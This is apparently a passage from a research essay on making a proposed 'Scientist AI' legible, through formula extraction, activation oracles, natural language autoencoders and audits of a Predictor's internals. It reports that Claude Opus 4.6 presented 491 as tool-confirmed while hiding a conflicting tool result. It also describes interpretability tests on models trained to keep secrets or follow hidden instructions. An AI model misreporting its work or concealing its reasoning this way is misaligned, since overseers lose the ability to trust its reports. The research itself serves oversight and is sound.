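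STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started to test directly whether authors understand their results. It requires a 20–30 minute video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author must appear in the video and explain the main ideas and difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference made this change because AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding them, and such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their own results.

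The rule tests only whether somebody can explain the paper. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow expects it to show that at least one author understands the work, but worries that it will disadvantage non-native English speakers. It also takes time, since the organizers thought they might receive 1,600 papers, and a 25-minute video for each would add up to 667 hours.

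LawZero could use a similar test for a Scientist AI. Experts would study one of its theories, put it away, explain it to a colleague and predict the outcome of a new case by hand. If they usually failed, the theory would be explicit but not legible, even if they had said it seemed clear.

### Surveyable proofs and opaque processes

Philosophers began to argue about unreadable proofs after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem. The theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Appel and Haken used a computer to check more cases than people could check by hand. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and check it for herself. Nobody could do this for the computer's part, so he concluded that belief in the theorem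 rested partly on something like an experiment.

Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to check whether it is correct, and that surveying isn't part of what makes it a proof. Proof checkers such as Lean support Teller's view. A mathematician has good reason to accept the classification without surveying 43 million lines if she trusts the small program that checks each step and has confirmed that the theorem's statement means what she thinks. The history of that proof also weakens the case for relying on surveys, since a hundred authors and their readers missed a false claim.

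But Tymoczko's question still matters to anyone who wants to learn from a theory, because a checker can't do the learning for her. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if someone with her abilities could never know them all.

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time, so a theory of a billion bits would be opaque to an astronomer with only an afternoon to read it. It wouldn't be essentially opaque, since she could read it in a year or divide it among colleagues. A theory whose central concept takes a million familiar terms to spell out might be essentially opaque, unless someone found a better way to think about the concept. The same theory can also be opaque to one reader and clear to another who has had years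 of training, so the practical question for a Scientist AI is how much of that training its users could get.

### Explanations in layers

Users of a Scientist AI could avoid reading a whole theory by starting from a summary and questioning it level by level. Bengio and colleagues add that another AI could do the questioning.

The classification shows how much this can help. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, provides a map of the proof that lets readers move between its main stages and the details. The Lean version contains about 2 million definitions and results. If an index put 20 of these under each heading, 20 of those headings under each higher heading, and so on, five levels would hold them all. A reader could then get from the top to any one of them by looking at about 100 entries.

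Layers make it easy for a reader to find the answer to a question she already has, but they are much less useful for finding an error she doesn't suspect. If 34 of the 2 million results contained a mistake, someone who examined 1,000 results at random would have less than a 2% chance of coming across one. An AI questioner could examine them all, but the reader would have to trust it, just as she has to trust automated labels.

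The summaries need checking as well. Scientific American reported in 2015 on a 350-page book that outlines the classification and is about a fortieth as long as the proof. Experts on the classification wrote it, and a doubtful reader can compare it with the articles it summarizes. In Lean, the computer also confirms that each result follows from the ones it uses. The Predictor's own probabilities would link a Scientist AI's layers, so a misleading summary and the details offered to support it could share the same error.

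### New words

A new word can make a theory much easier to read once people have learned it. "Group" replaces a description of transformations and how they combine, and a mathematician who knows the word no longer thinks about its definition. People have always extended their understanding this way, so they could still learn to read a theory full of unknown terms.

Whether a growing theory stays readable depends on how many terms readers can learn, and how fast. If a new concept takes an hour to master, 50 of them take a little over a week of full-time work, and 5,000 take two and a half years. Grandmasters learned something from a handful of AlphaZero's concepts, but nobody has tested whether people can learn thousands that depend on each other. The system may also change its theory before readers have learned it. The next large dataset might lead it to a slightly shorter way of dividing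 up the subject, and half of the old terms would go out of use.

LawZero could reduce this problem by choosing a language in which words that scientists already use take few bits and new definitions take extra bits. Theories in familiar terms would then start with a higher prior. But the prior would also favor existing ideas for reasons unrelated to their truth. If defining a new concept takes 100 extra bits, the theory that needs it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. Plentiful data would overcome this, but with scarce data the system could dismiss a true theory because people had no word for it.

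### Training for legibility

Developers can also train a system to write explanations that readers can check. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tried this with prover-verifier games on school mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, learned to judge whether they were correct. The prover's task was sometimes to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept and sometimes to write a wrong one that it would accept. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time also judged the prover's attempts at correct solutions more accurately.

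Because it was also trained to write legible solutions, the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answers. School mathematics is also an easy test of legibility, since the people who judged the solutions could have solved the problems themselves. The experiment can't show whether the method would work for a theory that no reader could have produced.

One model could find the answer without regard to style and another could rewrite it for people, which might avoid the loss of accuracy. Something similar already happens in mathematics. Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs better than the unreleased OpenAI model that produced the October papers, although Claude may be worse at finding them. Anthropic also thinks that a computer-checked proof shouldn't replace an explanation people can understand. A rewritten proof can use a different argument, because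 readers can check it without the original, but a rewritten explanation of a forecast is faithful only if it gives the same reasons as the original.

The 2026 design similarly separates the Explainer from the Predictor. Developers could train the Explainer to use short sentences and common words without changing what the Predictor ought to answer. But the Explainer might then leave out a complicated cause, such as how heat travels through a comet's layers of ice and dust, and give a simpler but less important one.

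How developers measured legibility would also matter, because LawZero has a rule against rewarding the effects of answers. A penalty on long sentences and rare words seems compatible with that rule, since a program can count them before anyone sees an answer. Using ratings from people who had read the explanations would break the rule.

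## Designs that combine stated theories with inspection

Training for legibility makes an explanation easier to read, but a clear explanation can still misdescribe the network that made the prediction. Inspecting the network could reveal the error, and the inspector could use a written theory to decide what to look for. Researchers have built or proposed several ways of combining written theories with inspection.

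| Design | Starts from | Produces | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula extraction | A trained network whose parts match parts of the problem | A short equation for each part | Someone has to choose the right parts in advance |
| Mechanistic World Models | Observations of several related systems | A library of reusable mechanisms | Nobody has built a complete one |
| Models that describe activations | A network's activations, sometimes with a question | Sentences | Another model writes the sentences |
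| Audit of a Scientist AI | The Predictor's activations and the latent statements it cites | A verdict on each statement | The inspector has to find the statement inside the network |

### Fitting a formula to part of a network

Searching raw data for an equation is very slow when many quantities interact. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore trained a network first. They gave it separate components that matched the parts of the problem, fitted a short formula to each component after training, and then replaced the components with the formulas.

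The network links every pair of bodies. One function computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each link. The network adds up the messages that reach a body, and a second function turns the total into an acceleration. If each function had a billion candidate formulas, fitting them separately would mean checking 2 billion formulas, while searching for both at once would mean checking 10¹⁸ combinations.

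Training did not require the network's messages to represent forces. In simulations of bodies that attract each other by an inverse-square law in two dimensions, an ordinary version with 100 numbers per message learned messages that were almost unrelated to the force (R² of 0.004). A version with a penalty on the size of the messages learned ones that closely matched the force (0.990). For electrically charged particles, the penalty did not produce messages that matched the force (0.004), but limiting each message to two numbers did (0.947).

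The team also applied the method to simulated dark matter, for which nobody had an exact formula, and found a new formula that predicts how concentrated dark matter is in one place from the masses of nearby structures. On data unlike the training data, the extracted formula predicted better than the network it came from.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, moved from simulations to the real solar system. They trained a similar network on 30 years of data for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. A single function computed the interaction for all 465 pairs. Each body also had one adjustable number, v, which played the part of its mass:

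acceleration = sum of the interactions on the body / v

They fixed the sun's v at 1, because doubling every v and every interaction would leave the accelerations unchanged. After training, they ran PySR on 500 input-output pairs from the interaction function.

PySR scores a formula by how much it reduces the error for each symbol it adds. Suppose a constant has an error of 0.50, a/d has 0.40 and a/d² has 0.01. Each formula has two more symbols than the one before, so a/d scores 0.05 and a/d² scores about 0.2. A correction that adds six more symbols and lowers the error to 0.009 scores 0.0002, so PySR selects a/d².

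The best formula for the solar system was Newton's law of gravity. When the team re-estimated the masses with it, the estimates were nearly perfect, and the formula then predicted orbits far more accurately than the network did.

A similar search on the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained had produced nonsense. The results probably differed because Lemos and colleagues built into their network the assumptions that forces add up, that every force has an equal and opposite one, and that acceleration is force divided by mass. The network only had to learn how the force depends on the masses and the distance. Lemos and colleagues accept that no method can find a theory without some such assumptions, but a biologist studying an unfamiliar process in cells may not know which to make. Posner and colleagues observe that equation discovery has succeeded mainly in rediscovering known laws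 of isolated physical systems. The dark matter formula is an exception.

A formula that predicts better than the network it came from can't be an exact description of that network. The formula's accuracy is useful to an astronomer who wants a law. But if she wants to know when the network's forecasts will fail, the formula may not reproduce the errors she needs to see.

One solution is to use the formula inside the network, so that it takes part in the prediction. The software package *SymTorch* (2026) replaces part of a network with a fitted formula, then lets the remaining parts continue training to make up for any errors this introduces. However, the remaining parts could learn to correct a wrong formula, and good predictions would then be weak evidence that the formula is right.

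The formula PySR scores highest may also differ from the true one. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) fits formulas to a network trained on data with 5% noise, and marks the highest-scoring formula separately from the one whose structure is closest to the true law. The reported error measures how well each formula matches the network's output, not the true system. Someone studying an unknown system would have the scores and errors but no true law to compare the formulas with.

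### Training a network to use reusable mechanisms

Lemos and colleagues decided in advance to use one function for all 465 pairs of bodies. A Mechanistic World Model, the design that Posner and colleagues propose, would have to learn which functions to share and which quantities those functions act on.

They define a mechanism as a pair, m = (Σ, f). Σ is a signature, which lists the types of quantity that go in and come out, and f is the rule that connects them. For gravity, the two would be:

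Σ: (mass, mass, distance) → force

f: force = G × mass₁ × mass₂ / distance²

The signature mentions types of quantity instead of particular bodies, so the same mechanism works for the sun and Mars or for Jupiter and one of its moons. A binding records which quantity fills which place. To explain a new planetary system, the model would ideally keep its gravity mechanism and add only new bindings. Training would look for the lowest total of:

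prediction error + complexity of the variables and mechanisms + a penalty for poor reuse

The complexity term resembles the length penalty in a Scientist AI. But here the network would predict by running the mechanisms, so the theory and the computation would be the same. The network couldn't fit ellipses while giving gravity as its theory, at least as long as people read the mechanisms correctly.

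Nobody has built the full design. Posner and colleagues compare ten earlier systems against six requirements, and none meets more than four. Some discover variables and others learn mechanisms, but none does both. COMET learns a library of modules that compete to explain how objects behave, and reuses them in new environments, but it handles only interactions between two objects and doesn't yet scale. In PoE-World, language models write small programs that together predict what happens next, but the system needs symbolic input and has been limited to simple, game-like worlds. SPARTAN works out which objects influence each other but doesn't learn reusable mechanisms. It is the only one of the ten whose architecture Posner and colleagues say could plausibly scale.

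Posner and colleagues expect a complete Mechanistic World Model to be interpretable by construction. That seems right for its layout, because a reader could see which mechanism acts on which variables. But the model would learn its own types, so the gravity mechanism might take "type 4, type 4, type 7" as input. Someone would still have to use the tools of microscope AI to find out that type 7 is distance. This would be easy for gravity and much harder for a quantity that no scientist has named. Posner and colleagues also concede that larger predictive models might develop some of these properties without special design.

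### Models that describe activations in words

A language model could supply the missing names. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. The question contains placeholders, and the program adds the other model's activations to the oracle's own at those positions. Training used about a million examples with known answers, such as the instructions the other model had received or the words just before or after the activations.

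The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models like these, so they had learned something general about reading activations.

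An oracle can also answer correctly without extracting anything from an activation beyond the surrounding text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs that text and answers from it, as any reader could. The released oracles also tended to give answers too vague to be wrong, and to make up details when asked for specifics.

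Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced both problems by using better training questions and activations from several layers. They also recommend asking the same question repeatedly. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but this discarded four fifths of the cases. Out of 100 cases, they would get about 18 right answers and one wrong one, compared with 47 right and 53 wrong from asking once.

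Oracles need training questions with known answers, which are hard to find for whatever a network knows and people don't. Researchers at Anthropic removed this requirement. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover h from the description alone:

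loss = |h − reconstructor(z)|²

The descriptions preserved enough information to explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Editing them could also change what the model did next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

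Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace this to the training goal. A description only has to let the reconstructor recover the right activation, and a false description can do that. Suppose the network is processing a report about a comet with a narrow core, and the verbalizer writes "astronomy report, comet near the sun, wide core". If the reconstructor recovers the activation equally well with "wide" and "narrow", training won't correct the word.

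Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this by letting the reconstructor choose between descriptions, treating the verbalizer's description as the true one. The reconstructor chose it over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to a false one, the reconstructor chose the original only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. There were only 35 of these comparisons, so the true rate could be at chance or well above it. The false claims were also about the conversation, which anyone can check, and not about what the model was planning.

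In a related test, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The test misses some real dependence, so 2% is a lower bound.

These descriptions are therefore, again, explanations written by a model. The verbalizer determines what they include, and its reward doesn't require them to be true. Because it starts as a copy of the model it describes, it may also share that model's misconceptions.

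Other kinds of training help with part of the problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) scored each description by the whole range of activations that would fit it, which slowed the growth of false claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. Doing this in a short final phase of training made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. Claims about what a network believes are harder to improve this way, because the judging model has no text to check them against.

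Bazzani and Mossing also found evidence that the descriptions can reveal knowledge a model doesn't state. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to guess the native language of people who wrote essays in English, and the period when books were written. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This is close to what microscope AI is for, although the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

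### Auditing a Scientist AI's Predictor

Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to return latent statements with its answers. Inspectors could start from those statements and check whether the Predictor's direct answer also depends on them.

The comet in the earlier example has a 0.30 chance of breaking up. The explanation for that estimate cites a core that is probably wide (0.8), and gives a 0.2 chance of breakup for wide cores and 0.7 for narrow ones. There is no Predictor to audit, but the distinctions Hu and colleagues draw suggest how an inspector would proceed.

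She would first check whether the Predictor represents the width of the core when it answers directly. She could fit a probe on comets whose cores astronomers have measured and test it on others. The probe's readings should rise and fall with the probability the Predictor gives when asked explicitly about the width.

She would then replace the representation with the one for a narrow core, which should raise the answer to 0.70, as in the earlier test. The swap should also change the forecast of how much gas the comet gives off, but not the forecast of when it passes the sun. Šekrst and Geld describe a test of this kind, in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one related to California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had represented something other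 than the state, the swap would probably have had a different effect.

The written statement makes the search much smaller, because the inspector can look for core width instead of trying to name every feature in a large dictionary. But she also has to look for influences the explanation leaves out, since a Predictor that uses core width may also use an astronomer's offhand remark.

LawZero could make the first step easier by training the Predictor to keep certain facts readable. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds simple readouts to a model during training and rewards the model when they recover chosen facts. Dingeto then checks the result with new probes that were not used in training. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, Dingeto simulated an adversary who edited explanations to contain lies but still reconstruct well. A new probe distinguished the lies from true claims with an AUROC of 0.95,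 compared with 0.51 for a model trained without RECAP.

For a Scientist AI, the method would work only for statements whose truth is known during training, such as those about measured core widths, and the truth of many latent statements isn't known then. The method also uses a reading tool during training, which carries the risks described earlier. The inspector would still have to test whether the forecast uses the width.

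### When the explanation and the internals disagree

Anthropic's researchers found a disagreement of this kind in a real model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had confirmed it, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by tracing the circuit, and found that both numbers influenced the answer but the model's own had more effect. The rigged tool made the disagreement visible, because with a working tool both sources would have given 491.

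Suppose the explanation for the comet cites the width of the core, but the inspector finds that the most influential feature is one she labelled "bright comet". Switching it off raises the direct answer from 0.30 to 0.55. She might conclude that the explanation is unfaithful and that the Predictor relies only on brightness.

But she may have mislabeled the feature. If bright comets in the records nearly always have wide cores, a feature for wide cores will be most active on bright comets.

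It's also possible that the explanation and the label are both right. The Predictor may treat brightness as evidence of a wide core, and then use the width to forecast the breakup. Switching off the brightness feature might lower the probability of a wide core from 0.8 to 0.3, which would produce exactly the change she saw:

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55

To separate these possibilities, she needs bright comets with narrow cores or faint comets with wide ones. She could describe comets whose core widths radar has measured, so that the Predictor doesn't have to infer them. She would then record both the feature and the direct answer.

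| What is happening | Bright comet, narrow core | Faint comet, wide core |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is unfaithful, and the Predictor goes by brightness | Feature on, answer near 0.2 | Feature off, answer near 0.7 |
| The label is wrong, and the feature tracks width | Feature off, answer near 0.7 | Feature on, answer near 0.2 |
| Both are right, and the Predictor infers width from brightness | Feature on, answer near 0.7 | Feature off, answer near 0.2 |

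The feature shows whether the label is right, and the answer shows whether the Predictor uses the width. If the feature stayed off for the bright comet with a narrow core and the answer was still 0.2, none of the three accounts would explain the result.

The radar measurement could itself change the result by making the Predictor use a width it normally doesn't, so she should also test comets without radar measurements. For these, she switches off the brightness feature while holding the internal representation of width at its original value. If the answer stays at 0.30, brightness affects it only through width. If it still rises to about 0.55, brightness affects it in a way the explanation doesn't mention. This test needs a reliable way to find the representation of width and hold it constant. Without one, she can say only how the Predictor treats comets with radar measurements.

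The inspector should run the comparison herself, although it would be quicker to have a verbalizer describe the activations and look for the cause in its description. Bazzani and Mossing tried something similar to the quicker method with Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A second language model then had to work out the cause from a description of the first model's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving early in the verbalizer's training, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.
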